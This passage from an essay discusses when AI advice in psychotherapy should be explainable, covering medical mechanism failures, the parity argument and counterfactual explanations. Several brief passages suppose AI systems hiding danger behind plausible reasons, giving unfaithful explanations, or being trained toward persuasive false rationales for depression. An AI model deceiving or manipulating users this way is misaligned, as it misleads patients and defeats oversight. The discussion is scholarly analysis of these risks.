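Surgeons made a similar mistake with breast cancer. William Halsted believed that it spread outwards from the breast, reaching the nearby lymph nodes before the rest of the body, so removing more tissue ought to save more lives. His radical mastectomy took out the breast, the chest muscles and the lymph nodes in the armpit. *Breast Cancer Surgery* describes how it could leave women with deformity, shoulder problems and chronic swelling. But the operation seemed to work, since according to *Oncoplastic and reconstructive breast surgery*, it reduced the rate at which cancer came back in the same area from 60% to 6%.

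But a randomised trial that began in 1971 found that women did not live longer after radical mastectomy than after less extensive surgery. *Twenty-five-year follow-up of a randomized trial comparing radical mastectomy, total mastectomy* (2002) reports results for 1,665 women. Those who had the less extensive operations died at 1.03 to 1.08 times the rate of those who had radical mastectomy, a difference that chance could easily explain. The trial couldn't exclude a difference of a few percentage points.

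The trial grew out of a rival theory from Bernard Fisher, who thought that breast cancer had often spread through the body before anyone found it. His theory fits the results better, but it may not apply to the small tumours that screening now detects. Mann (2025), in *ASBrS Keynote Address*, describes a study in which 201 women with low-risk tumours had an MRI scan to look for other cancers and skipped radiotherapy after surgery. Only about 1% had a local recurrence within five years, which he takes as a sign that many such cancers haven't spread. He quotes a colleague's complaint that once a hypothesis had someone's name attached, "it ceased to be a theory and became a bias".

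Single-session debriefing is an example from psychotherapy. A counsellor meets people soon after a traumatic event and encourages them to talk through it. This was meant to make PTSD less likely by helping people express and make sense of their feelings early. *Single session debriefing after psychological trauma* (2002) describes debriefing as standard practice at the time, despite conflicting evidence.

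Rose, Bisson and colleagues (2002), in *Psychological debriefing for preventing post traumatic stress disorder (PTSD)*, reviewed the trials and found no evidence that debriefing helped. Six to 13 months later, people who had been debriefed had slightly worse symptoms than those who had not, by 0.26 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.01 to 0.50). At three years the difference was 0.17, but the estimate was too uncertain to distinguish harm from benefit. Rose and colleagues concluded that compulsory debriefing should stop. *Revisiting the debriefing debate*, which looked at trauma at work, found no consistent benefit overall, though it includes four controlled studies that found a benefit and one that found harm.

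The theory behind debriefing was plausible, since patients also recall their trauma in EMDR and trauma-focused CBT, which are effective treatments for PTSD. But people who already have PTSD are different from people who had a car accident last week, most of whom will recover without help. *Treatment of posttraumatic stress disorder (PTSD)* suggests that going over the event repeatedly may interfere with this natural recovery. This explanation is also plausible, but that isn't enough to show it is correct.

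### Plausible and established mechanisms

A mechanism is plausible if it fits what people already know, and established if there is good evidence that it produces the effect. Broadbent makes a similar distinction between showing how one thing could cause another and showing how it does. The heart drugs, radical mastectomy and debriefing all had plausible mechanisms that many practitioners treated as established.

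Plausible mechanisms are easy to overrate because each step sounds likely by itself. If a theory has four independent steps, each with an 80% chance of being right, the chance that all four are right is 0.8⁴, or about 41%. Evidence for one step may add little support for the others. Doctors could see that the heart drugs suppressed extra beats and that radical mastectomy reduced local recurrence, but in both cases a later step failed.

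A theory can also be right about every step and still give the wrong prediction, because another process cancels the effect. In the 1930s Nikolai Anitschkow had compelling evidence that cholesterol in food damages rabbits' arteries, and that the same process occurs in humans. But cholesterol didn't do the same damage in rats and several other animals, perhaps because they had some way of counteracting it. Williamson thinks scientists were right not to consider it established that dietary cholesterol damages human arteries until they could rule out that humans counteract it too.

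An established mechanism can be more informative than a small trial. Some newborns' lungs are too immature to supply enough oxygen to their blood. In early non-randomised studies, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body seemed to raise survival from about 20% to about 80%. Doctors knew what the babies lacked and how the machine supplied it. Researchers still ran at least five randomised trials, in which babies in the comparison groups died. Williamson agrees with the philosopher John Worrall that the trials were arguably unnecessary. Unlike the theory behind the heart drugs, this theory was supported by a large apparent effect on survival itself. No psychotherapy's mechanism is nearly as well understood.

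### How a readable program exposed an error

Knowing how an advisor works can be useful even when nobody understands how the treatment works. London discusses a pneumonia example that Rich Caruana and colleagues published in 2015. Researchers had trained several kinds of program on the same hospital records. The most accurate was a neural network, which nobody could read. Another program produced readable rules, including one that asthma lowers the risk of death. Doctors knew that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, so they could see that something was wrong. The neural network had probably picked up the same pattern.

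The usual test of accuracy would not have exposed the problem. Researchers normally set aside some of the records and check a program's predictions against what happened to those patients. But the asthma patients in those records had also received the intensive care that made them look low-risk. Suppose 5% of people with asthma die when they get intensive care and 20% die when they don't, while 10% of other patients die. A program that predicts 5% for people with asthma will pass the test, but a hospital deciding whom to send home needs to know that 20% of them die without intensive care.

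Caruana and colleagues preferred a program that shows how much each factor contributes to the predicted risk, so that doctors can find the figure for asthma and change it. London thinks the original prediction was right for patients receiving usual care, and replies that a hospital could use it to find patients who need more than usual care. He adds that the survival of every patient in the records depended partly on treatment, so the problem probably isn't limited to asthma. With fuller information about treatment, even a simple program would have learned that asthma is dangerous without intensive care. He also worries that people who can read a program will mistake its associations for causes.

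London is right that correcting one figure could leave similar problems in place. Also, reading a program helps only people who know enough to spot a mistake. If the doctors had not already known that asthma was dangerous, they might have thought the rule was a discovery.

The rule revealed the danger by showing doctors how the program was using one fact about a patient, even though it didn't explain how pneumonia kills people or how intensive care saves them. The same could happen in mental health care, where treatment mechanisms are much less certain. Suppose a clinic uses a program to decide which depressed patients to see first. In the program's training data, patients who mention suicidal thoughts do better than average because clinics usually see them urgently, so the program moves such patients to the back of the queue. Anyone who discovered this could stop it without knowing how any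 psychotherapy works. It can therefore make sense to ask for an AI system's advisor mechanism in a field where experts cannot supply a treatment mechanism.

### When a mechanism should change a decision

A mechanism justifies relying on advice only as far as good evidence supports the mechanism, and it is most useful where there is little trial evidence. Trials already show that behavioural activation helps people like the patient with depression, so a disputed theory about why it helps adds little to her reasons for trying it. If a company used the same theory to argue that its untested chatbot would help teenagers, the argument would depend mostly on the theory, and the evidence for the theory is too mixed to justify that.

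Suppose the patient's neighbour is also depressed and gets the same advice to go cycling, but he has severe heart disease. Trials of behavioural activation may not have included anyone like him. But doctors have very good evidence of how exercise can strain a heart that is short of blood, so he should talk to his doctor before cycling, even if every trial of the advice has succeeded.

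## The argument that AI and human experts should meet the same standard

A clinic might refuse to let a program decide which depressed patients to see first until someone can inspect how it uses each fact about them. A senior psychologist previously made those decisions, and nobody could inspect how she used those facts either. In 2019 the philosopher John Zerilli and three colleagues argued in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* that this double standard is usually unjustified. Critics treat their paper as the leading statement of the parity argument.

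### Two premises

Hill (2024), in *Against the double standard argument in AI ethics*, reduces the argument to two premises and a conclusion:

1. Opaque AI systems are no less transparent than people who make decisions.
2. If that is so, it is a mistake to complain that opaque AI should be more transparent.
3. Therefore, the complaint is a mistake.

Zerilli and colleagues support the first premise partly with evidence that people often misreport why they made a choice. They add that AI systems can give the same kind of explanation as people do. They draw on the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who held that people can explain something's behaviour by its physics, by its design, or by treating it as if it had beliefs and desires. Dennett called the last of these the *intentional stance*, and people routinely use it to explain each other's behaviour. For example, if Mary stays at home on Saturday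 night, her friends want to hear that she is saving for a house, and a description of her brain cells would not help them.

A car insurer's program could offer something similar by telling a customer that driving at night counted against her, or that she would have got the cheapest price if she had done no more than a tenth of her driving at night. Zerilli and colleagues think people should have a right to an explanation of such decisions, and that this kind should be enough. They object to a report by a House of Lords committee that wanted to hold back any AI system with a substantial impact on people's lives until it could fully explain its decisions, a requirement that doctors and judges could not meet.

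Their argument is about the advisor mechanism. The literature review *The ethical requirement of explainability for AI-DSS in healthcare* uses "double standard argument" for a different point, that doctors' decisions often have no theory behind them either. That point is about the treatment mechanism, as are London's examples of aspirin and lithium.

### Whether AI is as transparent as people

The first premise is too sweeping, since neither therapists nor models are more opaque in every case. Peters (2022), in *Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons*, gives another reason to doubt it. He argues that when people give a reason for a decision, they tend to align their later behaviour with that reason, so an explanation that was false at first can become true.

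Some of his evidence comes from follow-ups to the experiment with swapped photographs. When researchers later showed participants the same pairs of faces, those who had explained a choice they never made chose the face they had defended. In another study, people rated a political statement, and researchers then told some of them, falsely, that they had supported the opposite view. Many didn't notice and gave reasons for that view. Their attitudes moved toward it, and the change was still there a week later, especially among people who had given reasons.

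A therapist might change in the same way. If she says she recommended bike rides because her patient had withdrawn from friends, she may start to look for withdrawal in her other patients, even if a workshop prompted the advice. Peters adds that other people criticise those who don't act on the reasons they give, which encourages people to be consistent.

He contrasts this with AI systems in which one program makes decisions and another explains them. For example, the deciding program might predict reoffending partly from ethnicity, while the explaining program cites age, because age and ethnicity are correlated in the records. The explanation would often give the right prediction, but it would stay false until a programmer noticed, because the explaining program has no influence on the deciding one.

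This difference is real, but it helps the patient less than it might seem to. She wants to know why her therapist gave this advice last week, and the therapist's later consistency can't change what the reason was. The pressure to be consistent is also weaker in therapy than in a courtroom, because sessions are private and each patient sees only her own treatment. A chatbot that runs on a language model also doesn't quite fit Peters's description, because any reason it states becomes part of the text it continues and can affect what it says next. That influence normally ends with the conversation, while a therapist's stated reasons can also affect how she treats other patients.

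Peters also defends expert intuition. A therapist may have learned a rule in training, applied it deliberately for years, and then forgotten it, so that she now notices only a hunch. The hunch is opaque but has a respectable source, whereas a program may have picked up a correlation no one has ever thought about. Peters accepts that people can absorb prejudices in the same way. The contrast is also weaker for a chatbot such as Therabot, which learned from expert-curated dialogues.

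Peters still does not demand complete transparency from AI. In *Living with Uncertainty*, Peters (2024) suggests that such a demand may be excessive even in science, where people accept some uncertainty about every conclusion they draw from evidence. *Deep opacity and AI* (2025) similarly answers the charge of a double standard by asking only for "justification to an extent". According to *What Is It That You Don't Understand?* (2026), neural networks and human minds both remain partly inscrutable, but there are still moral and legal reasons to try to interpret AI. All three positions allow a stricter standard for AI than for people, without requiring complete transparency.

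### Whether equal transparency would be enough

Hill is willing to grant that AI is as transparent as people, but he denies that this settles the matter, because what remains hidden might be worse in one than in the other. People's hidden mental processes developed slowly and in similar environments, so they are fairly stable and much the same from person to person. AI systems change quickly, learn from very different data, and have different goals.

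Hill's most dramatic example is the fear, which he attributes to the philosopher Nick Bostrom among others, that an AI system might carry out its instructions by turning the universe into paper clips. No human decision-maker would do that, however little we understand the human brain. If the AI system could also give plausible reasons for its decisions, as people do, those reasons might hide the danger. Hill admits that Bostrom may be wrong about the danger, but he objects that showing AI to be as transparent as people does not answer Bostrom.

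Hill's other example is discrimination. Zerilli and colleagues respond to worries about biased programs by pointing out that people are biased too, and they suggest that compulsory software updates could do for machines what continuing education does for professionals. Hill thinks this is a good answer if programs only copy human prejudice, but he worries that they will also create new kinds of prejudice and new ways to hide it.

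The same could happen in therapy. Supervisors know that a tired therapist may forget to ask about suicidal thoughts, so they can check for it. A chatbot might always remember to ask but give worse advice to people who make spelling mistakes, which few supervisors would think to check for.

Hill offers little evidence that people's hidden processes are safe, and prejudice shows that many are not. But his argument still works if people know more about how therapists go wrong than about how chatbots do, because they then have a reason to examine chatbots more closely, even if chatbots turn out to be safer. He also applies the same test to people and machines. He says we should not trust a new kind of human who changed as fast as AI and might be as indifferent to our concerns, and that AI might deserve equal treatment if it were uniform, slow to change and as predictable as people. People should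 therefore demand less extra transparency from a particular system as they learn how it behaves.

Günther and Kasirzadeh (2021), in *Algorithmic and human decision making*, give two further arguments for a double standard. One begins with the crash of a Boeing 737 MAX that killed 189 people. A failed sensor sent the wrong angle to a program that controlled the plane's stability, and the program pushed the nose down. From the intentional stance, the program "believed" that the plane was pointing too high and "decided" to correct it. This description is true in a sense, but it wouldn't help anyone prevent the next crash. To do that, engineers had to know that the design relied heavily on one sensor.

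People malfunction too, and then their design also matters. Günther and Kasirzadeh give the example of a patient whose neurological disorder makes him shout obscenities. Saying that he wanted to insult anyone would be misleading. But researchers often can't trace human behaviour to the wiring of the brain, and they have a better chance of tracing a program's behaviour to its design. Designers can also change a program far more easily than anyone can change a brain, so they have more responsibility for what the program does. Günther and Kasirzadeh conclude that the higher standard should be the default, though they accept that other considerations could override it, such as losing a breakthrough that only an opaque system could provide.

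This argument works well for chatbots that have caused harm. If a chatbot tells a patient to stop taking her antidepressants, it isn't enough for the company to report that the chatbot "thought" she had recovered. The fault might be in the training data, the company's instructions to the model, or a limit on how much of the conversation the model could use, and each would need a different repair.

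Their other argument is about programs whose workings don't correspond to anything people have words for. An image-recognition program might decide whether a photograph contains a dog by multiplying and dividing the colour values of several pixels in a way that has no obvious meaning. Nobody can truthfully say what the program "believed" about dogs, and a second program built to explain the first may describe something other than what the first one did. Günther and Kasirzadeh say that people must then explain the program's design instead.

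If they are right, this counts against the first premise, because such a program can't give the kind of reasons that people give. But it is a weaker case for a stricter demand, because a list of multiplications would satisfy that demand without telling a patient anything useful. A therapy chatbot also has the opposite problem, since it can produce ordinary reasons as easily as advice, and it is hard to find out whether those reasons are faithful.

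Transparency may still have value even if the parity argument succeeds. *Data over dialogue* (Hatherley, 2023) reprints an article on medical AI that Hatherley wrote with Robert Sparrow and Mark Howard. They regard the comparison with human opacity as a powerful objection to banning opaque systems, but they point out that doctors could still prefer systems they can interpret. They add that a less accurate system may do more good if doctors respond to it better. For example, suppose an opaque program picks the right treatment for 70 patients in 100, but therapists follow it only half the time because they distrust it. About 35 patients would get the right treatment through the program. An interpretable program that is right for 65 patients, and that therapists follow 60% of the time, would get the right treatment to about 39.

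### Compared with what

Kempt, Heilinger and Nagel (2022), in *Relative explainability and double standards in medical decision-making*, seek a position between the two sides. On what they call the absolute view, AI has to be explainable whatever people can do. They prefer a relative view, on which the right amount of explanation depends on what the alternatives offer. Ideally, a doctor would deduce a diagnosis from symptoms and known causes. In practice she often uses heuristics, mental shortcuts that save time by ignoring some of the evidence. Her colleagues accept this because the shortcuts work well enough, so it would be unfair to compare AI with the ideal doctor.

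They still think AI should face a higher standard in one respect. A doctor who uses a shortcut has chosen it, and she can drop it and order more tests if the result looks wrong, so it makes sense to hold her responsible. But an AI system may supply the information she starts from, so she might have no practical way to opt out, and it would be unfair to blame her for an error she couldn't detect.

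Kempt and colleagues propose that most of the explaining happen when regulators approve the system. Doctors don't have to explain the chemistry of the drugs they prescribe, because someone has already tested the drugs and listed their side effects on a leaflet. Similarly, specialists could test an AI system and examine how it works before doctors use it. Doctors and patients would then need only enough information to interpret its results. Kempt and colleagues call this a higher standard but not a double standard, since drugs face a similar one.

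The comparison with drugs is helpful, but a drug doesn't change after approval, and a doctor can decide when not to use it. Someone who talks to a chatbot alone has no doctor responsible for interpreting the results. These differences seem to strengthen the case for careful approval.

Both papers also assume that AI should outperform people. Kempt and colleagues would not certify a system that can't be said to be better than human experts. Zerilli and colleagues concede that a double standard would probably be justified if AI could become much more accurate and less discriminatory than people, since there would otherwise be little reason to use it. Psychotherapy offers another reason to use AI, because a chatbot that is somewhat worse than a good therapist could still help someone who can't see a therapist for six months. The fair comparison for that person is between using the chatbot and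 spending those months on a waiting list.

That comparison could also become an excuse for giving poorly served patients worse care. Kempt, Freyer and Nagel (2022), in *Justice and the normative standards of explainability in healthcare*, examine the tendency to lower standards in particular settings and defend a standard of explanation that is still ambitious. A reasonable compromise would let the lack of therapists affect how good a chatbot has to be, while still requiring its makers to describe its limits honestly.

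### Differences that might justify a stricter demand

People have relied on human advisors for thousands of years and on chatbots for only a few. Their long experience gives them some idea of what to expect from a therapist, but this track record is weaker than it sounds. Although trials have tested psychotherapy in general, few people have counted how many of a particular therapist's clients got better. Chatbots' shorter track record is still a good reason to ask for more evidence about them. Trials and monitoring could provide that evidence, so a short track record doesn't by itself justify asking for a mechanism.

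*Shared psychology* is a better reason. A patient knows from her own life what it is like to be tired, distracted or embarrassed, so she has some chance of noticing when her therapist is. Neither she nor the people who test a chatbot have such a guide to it, and the testers will tend to look for the mistakes that people make. Examining how the model uses what patients write might reveal a problem that nobody thought to test for, just as examining the readable program revealed what it had learned about asthma from the hospital records. This supports requiring the advisor mechanism, as far as researchers can provide it.

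*Licensing and liability* also set therapists apart. Unlike a chatbot, a therapist can lose her licence, her reputation or a lawsuit. Zerilli and colleagues reply that people need such threats because they have motives that can lead them astray, while machines have no such motives. But the company that makes the chatbot does have motives, and it may profit if lonely users talk to the chatbot for longer, whether or not that helps them. Holding the company liable is the obvious remedy, and liability works better if investigators can find out what went wrong. This is a stronger reason to require companies to keep records and open their systems to investigators after an accident than to require an explanation before anyone uses the chatbot.

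Some opacity is also deliberate. *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (2026) treats intentional secrecy as an old legal problem that has reappeared in AI systems. The parity argument doesn't defend such secrecy. Therapists can't report every cause of their advice because they don't know them all, whereas a company may know how its chatbot chooses whom to refer to a crisis line and still refuse to say. Grant, Behrends and Basl (2023) go further in *What we owe to decision-subjects*, arguing that people who rely on opaque systems sometimes fail in their duties to those affected.

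Günther and Kasirzadeh mention privacy only in a footnote, where they suggest that people may escape intrusive scrutiny because they have a right to privacy and machines don't. A therapist could reasonably refuse to let her employer scan her brain or record all her conversations, but testing a chatbot in thousands of conversations with invented patients doesn't wrong it. The chatbot's lack of a right to privacy removes an objection to inspecting it, but someone still has to show that the inspection is worth doing. The people who use the chatbot do have a right to privacy, so it is better to test it with invented patients than with real users' conversations.

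Inspecting a chatbot is often worthwhile because it costs less than inspecting a human expert. If two advisors carry the same risk, and it costs $100 to check one and $100,000 to check the other, it is fair to check only the first. Günther and Kasirzadeh rely on a similar principle when they argue that decisions should be as transparent as is feasible at a reasonable cost. This principle doesn't justify inspections that reveal nothing, and current methods for tracing a model's reasoning often reveal little. It also doesn't justify replacing a good chatbot with a worse one that is easier to inspect, unless the benefits of easier inspection make up for the loss.

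The *speed of change* in AI programs creates a problem that rarely arises with human experts. Hatherley (2025), in *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making*, describes a doctor who enters a patient's details into a program and gets a diagnosis. After an update, she enters the same details for a similar patient and gets a different diagnosis. The newer diagnosis may be worse, because retraining can make a program less accurate overall or for some groups. Her situation is an example of what Hatherley calls *update opacity*, users' inability to understand how or why an update has changed a system. He also cites a 2019 study in which updates sharply reduced the accuracy of people working with a program, because they had learned when to trust the old version. Their accuracy recovered once they learned how the new version behaved.

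*Update Opacity* (2026) adds that whether a change is opaque depends on the user as well as the system. A technical report on the new version might satisfy an engineer but be useless to a nurse who has three minutes to read it. Zerilli and colleagues compare updates to continuing education, but a therapist who returns from a course still remembers her patients and can tell them how her views have changed. Frequent changes therefore justify asking a company what changed and whether it has repeated its tests, and the company could avoid much of this burden by not changing the model.

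### Ten thousand therapists or one model

The remaining difference is that every copy of a model can make the same mistake. Suppose 10,000 therapists have 100 clients each, and each therapist independently has a 1% chance of a flaw that harms all her clients. On average, 100 therapists will have the flaw and harm 10,000 clients. If one model with the same 1% chance of such a flaw advises all one million clients, the average number harmed is also 10,000.

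The number of harmed clients varies much more around that average with the model than with the therapists. The number of flawed therapists has a standard deviation of √(10,000 × 0.01 × 0.99), or about 9.95, which corresponds to about 995 harmed clients. For the model, the standard deviation is 1,000,000 × √(0.01 × 0.99), or about 99,500 harmed clients. There is a 95% chance that between about 8,000 and 12,000 of the therapists' clients will be harmed, whereas with the model there is a 99% chance that no clients will be harmed and a 1% chance that all 1,000,000 will be.

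Each client has a 1% risk whether she sees a therapist or uses an AI, so the calculation gives her no reason to prefer a therapist. A health service does have a reason, because it might find new therapists for 10,000 people but could not find them for a million at once. It could also more easily notice a flaw that affected only some therapists' clients, because it could compare them with the others.

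The comparison is unfair to the model if therapists share mistakes, and they often do. Many offered debriefing after trauma because they had learned the same theory. Suppose the correlation between any two therapists' flaws is 0.01 instead of zero, which is far too small to notice by comparing two therapists. The standard deviation for therapists then rises from 995 clients to about 10,000. Using several models would reduce the spread for AI. With ten models that each serve 100,000 clients and fail independently, the standard deviation would be about 31,500 clients. But models that learned from much of the same text may not fail independently.

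One model is also much cheaper to test than every therapist. If a test cost $100,000 per advisor and let the health service find and fix 90% of flaws, testing the model would reduce the expected number of clients harmed from 10,000 to 1,000, at about $11 for each person spared. Testing every therapist would produce the same benefit but cost $1 billion, or about $111,000 for each person spared.

A model's flaws are also easier to repair. If monitoring exposed the flaw after it had harmed 1% of the model's clients, and the company fixed it at once, the worst case would be 10,000 people harmed, and the expected number would fall to 100. Monitoring helps only if the harm appears gradually and someone notices it. A chatbot that slowly made its users more isolated might harm most of them before anyone saw a pattern.

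Zerilli and colleagues doubt that the number of people affected can justify a special rule for AI. They point out that a supreme court's decisions also bind millions of people, and say that a high standard should apply to any high-stakes decision, whoever makes it. They are right that reach is what matters. Under their rule, a treatment manual that 10,000 therapists follow deserves more scrutiny than a chatbot with 100 users, but a popular chatbot deserves much more scrutiny than a single therapist. A regulator could apply the same rule to chatbots and therapists and still require far more of a popular chatbot.

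The calculation doesn't determine what the scrutiny should consist of. Trials would catch some flaws, and examining the mechanism would give the health service a chance to find the others before a million people have used the model.

### Asking more of therapists

Someone who dislikes double standards could also remove them by asking more of human experts. The downside for psychotherapy would depend heavily on what she asked for.

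A rule that therapists may use only treatments with a fully known mechanism would end psychotherapy, since no therapy in use could meet it. Patients would lose treatments that help them, with no benefit from holding therapists and AI to the same standard.

She might instead require therapists to explain how they reached each recommendation. Therapists already give reasons, so they could easily comply, but the rule would be hard to enforce because it is difficult to tell which reasons reflect how they actually reached the recommendation. Zerilli and colleagues mention a classic experiment in which people asking to jump the queue for a photocopier succeeded more often when they added "because I have to make copies", which is no reason at all. If patients and supervisors are as easily satisfied, the rule would produce more paperwork without making therapists any easier to understand.

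Testing therapists' explanations properly would take a lot of their time. Suppose an examiner wants to know whether a mention of lost hobbies raises the chance that a therapist recommends behavioural activation from 50% to 70%. To have an 80% chance of detecting this effect, she would have to show the therapist about 93 invented cases that mention lost hobbies and 93 that don't. At ten minutes each, it would take 31 hours to check one influence on one therapist. For 10,000 therapists, it would take 310,000 hours that they could have spent with patients, whereas a company could put the same cases to a chatbot in an afternoon.

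Measuring results would be much more practical. Zerilli and colleagues distinguish between checking an expert's qualifications and checking how well she does the job, and they think sensitive work such as social work and medical screening needs both. Most therapists face mainly the first kind. If their clients spent a few minutes filling in a questionnaire before each session, therapists could find out which clients were getting worse, something they often fail to notice. Clinics would have to allow for how ill the clients were at the start, or therapists with the most difficult clients would look like the worst, and some might stop accepting such clients.

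## What an explanation does for the person being advised

Even if large trials showed that a chatbot's advice was as good as a therapist's, people who use it might still want to know why it recommends what it does. They may need its reasons, which a good track record doesn't supply, to make up their own minds or to object when a clinic uses the same kind of system to decide something about them.

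### A recommendation to remove both breasts

In *On the Justified Use of AI Decision Support in Evidence-Based Medicine*, Holm (2023) contrasts two views about when a doctor may use the output of an opaque AI system. On the *Explanation View*, she may use it only if she can get an explanation that lets her understand why the system produced it. On the *Validation View*, which is close to London's position, she may use it if the system has met the standards of safety and reliability that apply to drugs and medical devices. The two views conflict over systems that have met those standards but that nobody can explain.

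Holm defends the Explanation View for decisions that doctor and patient should make together. In *shared decision-making*, they discuss the best available evidence, and the patient uses it to work out what she prefers. In an example Holm borrows from Bjerring and Busch, an opaque system ranks the treatments for a woman with breast cancer. It ranks removing both breasts first and lists the likely side effects. Her doctor knows that the system is very accurate but can't tell her why this operation is more likely to have good results than the alternatives. Holm thinks accuracy isn't enough to justify deferring to the system here, though he accepts that it may be enough for decisions that patients don't need to share.

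The example is persuasive, but when the woman asks "why", she could be asking about the treatment mechanism, the advisor mechanism or the rationale. To make her decision, she mostly needs the rationale, and above all a comparison with the other options. She might reasonably refuse to have both breasts removed if it would raise her chance of being alive in ten years from 90% to 91%, but she would probably agree if it would raise it from 60% to 90%. She doesn't need to know how the system calculated either figure to weigh it against what she would lose.

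She also needs to know what counts as a good result in the system's recommendations. Holm points out that a choice of treatment depends on the patient's values as well as the evidence, since a treatment might stop her from doing something very important to her. A system that ranks treatments only by survival leaves those values out. Its developers could tell her doctor which outcomes it uses to rank treatments, even if they couldn't trace how it reached a particular recommendation.

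Holm's argument therefore seems to support a weaker requirement than the Explanation View. Knowing how the system produced its output might help the doctor catch a mistake, such as a test result from the wrong patient, but the woman wouldn't learn from it whether the operation is right for her. *Explainability, Public Reason, and Medical Artificial Intelligence* similarly argues that the understanding people need from medical AI does not generally include the mechanism behind its decisions.

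A human surgeon could usually give the woman a rationale, with survival figures where trials exist. The surgeon could also outline how the treatment works, but her account of what led her to recommend the operation would be less reliable. Even a clear and confident rationale can be wrong, as the one for radical mastectomy was.

### Contesting a decision and changing the next one

A patient whom a clinic has already turned away needs different information from one deciding whether to consent to treatment. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (Huang and Grote, 2026) distinguishes contestability from recourse. *Contestability* means having information she can use as grounds for demanding that the clinic revoke or review its decision. *Recourse* means knowing what she could change to get a better decision next time.

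For both purposes, she needs to know something about how the advisor works. A *counterfactual explanation* is a simple way to tell her. It describes how a different input would have changed the output, for example "you would have got the loan if your income had been $5,000 higher". Companies can generate these explanations cheaply without understanding how the system works internally.

A counterfactual that is useful for recourse is rarely useful for contesting a decision, because recourse depends on things that people can change, and complaints of discrimination usually concern things that they can't. In one of Huang and Grote's examples, a program rejects a job applicant called Kenji. He would have got the job with one more year of experience, so he can see what to do next. He would also have got it if he had been white, which gives him grounds to demand a review.

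Kenji may also need many counterfactuals. A program might reject him even if he were white, and even if he were a woman, but accept him if he were a white woman. To rule out discrimination, someone has to check combinations as well as single features. With *n* features that shouldn't matter, each with one alternative, there are 2^*n* − 1 combinations to test, which is 7 for three features and 1,023 for ten. A company that wants to avoid complaints can reveal only the harmless counterfactuals.

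Other mistakes require expert knowledge to spot. Huang and Grote imagine a program that predicts a high risk of chronic fatigue for Yaojun because he is vegan. Vegan diets often contain less iron, and a lack of iron can cause fatigue, so the pattern generally makes sense. But Yaojun has thalassaemia, a blood disorder that tends to leave him with too much iron. The counterfactual "if you were not vegan, your risk would not be high" helps him object only if he knows all this. For clerical errors, counterfactuals are less useful than showing people their records and asking whether the records are correct.

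Huang and Grote suggest letting people put several questions of their own to the system, with help from a case worker who knows the law and the subject. This would cost more than an automatic explanation, and the number of questions would have to be limited to protect other people's data. But without such help, an accurate explanation may still be useless. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) credits Edwards and Veale with noticing that no legal right to an explanation would solve this problem.

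In mental health care, recourse can also have bad effects. Suppose a clinic's program puts a depressed patient near the end of the queue, and she learns that she would have had an earlier appointment if she had reported worse symptoms. The obvious way to use this information is to exaggerate her symptoms. But if the program gave her a later appointment because she mentioned suicidal thoughts, she should be able to find that out and demand an immediate review.

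Grant and colleagues would probably say the clinic had wronged her. They think decision-makers owe the people they decide about *duties of consideration*, which concern both knowledge and action. The clinic wouldn't know how its program had used the most important fact about her, and it would have acted on that fact in the wrong way. This would be a reason against using the program even if it ordered the rest of the queue well.

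### Advice that a person is free to ignore

The patient whose chatbot suggests bike rides decides for herself whether to go, so the chatbot has no decision to revoke. If she wants different advice, she can tell it more about herself or close the app. So the duties that go with contestability and recourse hardly apply. The company still has a duty not to mislead her and to tell her what she needs to know to decide, such as how good the evidence is, what else might help, when she should talk to a doctor first, and whether a bicycle shop paid for the recommendation.

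But advice is sometimes hard to ignore. An insurer might refuse to pay for a woman's therapist until she has tried the chatbot for six weeks. The chatbot might classify her as not needing a crisis line and never mention one, so she has no chance to disagree. These are decisions about her, and the people responsible owe her reasons for them, even if the chatbot labels everything it tells her a suggestion.

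### When the rationale is part of the treatment

In the contextual model of psychotherapy, a believable rationale helps a patient by giving her hope, so it can do some good even if it is false. Surgery is different, because a patient's belief in the surgeon's theory doesn't remove a tumour.

Therapists sometimes give false rationales by mistake. A therapist might tell her patient that EMDR works by improving communication between the two halves of the brain, because she was taught this in training and has never heard of the studies that found no such improvement. She ought to keep up with research, but she hasn't lied. Suppose another therapist knows about the studies and gives the same explanation anyway, because her patients find it encouraging. She could argue that they came to recover from PTSD, not to learn neuroscience, and that the treatment works.

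People act on the reasons they hear, which is a problem when those reasons are false. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations in Medical AI* (Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring, 2026) describes a manager who rejects a proposal by citing a real shortage of money, but actually fears it would affect his own role. The shortage is a good reason to reject the proposal, but anyone who responds by raising the money will be disappointed. A false rationale for EMDR could do more damage. A patient who has trouble moving her eyes might conclude that the therapy can't help her, although the eye movements may not be necessary.

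The benefit of lying may also be small. In the RESiLIENT trial, the benefit of everything in the programme apart from the CBT skills was small and no longer detectable by week 26. A therapist's explanation may do more than an app's, but a false rationale should be compared with an honest one, which can also give hope. The therapist could say that EMDR has helped many people with PTSD, that it may work by making the memory less vivid, and that researchers still disagree about this. The case for deceiving patients is weak without evidence that they do worse with this version, which researchers could test by randomly assigning patients to a confident or a tentative explanation.

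The same rule should apply to chatbots. The company that trains a chatbot can mislead people, even if it may be unclear whether the chatbot itself can lie. Suppose the company rewards the chatbot whenever users follow its advice. Training will then favour whichever rationale persuades the most users to follow it, and true rationales will have an advantage only if they are more convincing. The chatbot could give a million people the same false account of depression without anyone at the company intending it.

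Hackenburg and colleagues (June 2026), in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, found that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. They did not study therapy, but a system that can persuade strangers to donate can probably make a weak theory of depression sound convincing.

### Whether explanations help people reject bad advice

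Even a company that means to be honest may give its users misleading explanations. In *Beware explanations from AI in health care*, Babic, Gerke and colleagues (2021) criticise explanations that come from a second program built to approximate an opaque one. These explanations may not reflect how the opaque program works, and changing a few pixels of an image can change them a great deal. Babic and colleagues warn that they will give doctors "ersatz understanding", a false impression of understanding the opaque program better, and would prefer regulators to ask for good clinical trials.

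They make an exception for rationing. They think a program that decides which patients get scarce dialysis machines should follow rules that people can read, even if that makes it less accurate, because fairness requires a clear procedure. The clinic's queue for depressed patients seems to fall under this exception, while advice to go cycling does not.

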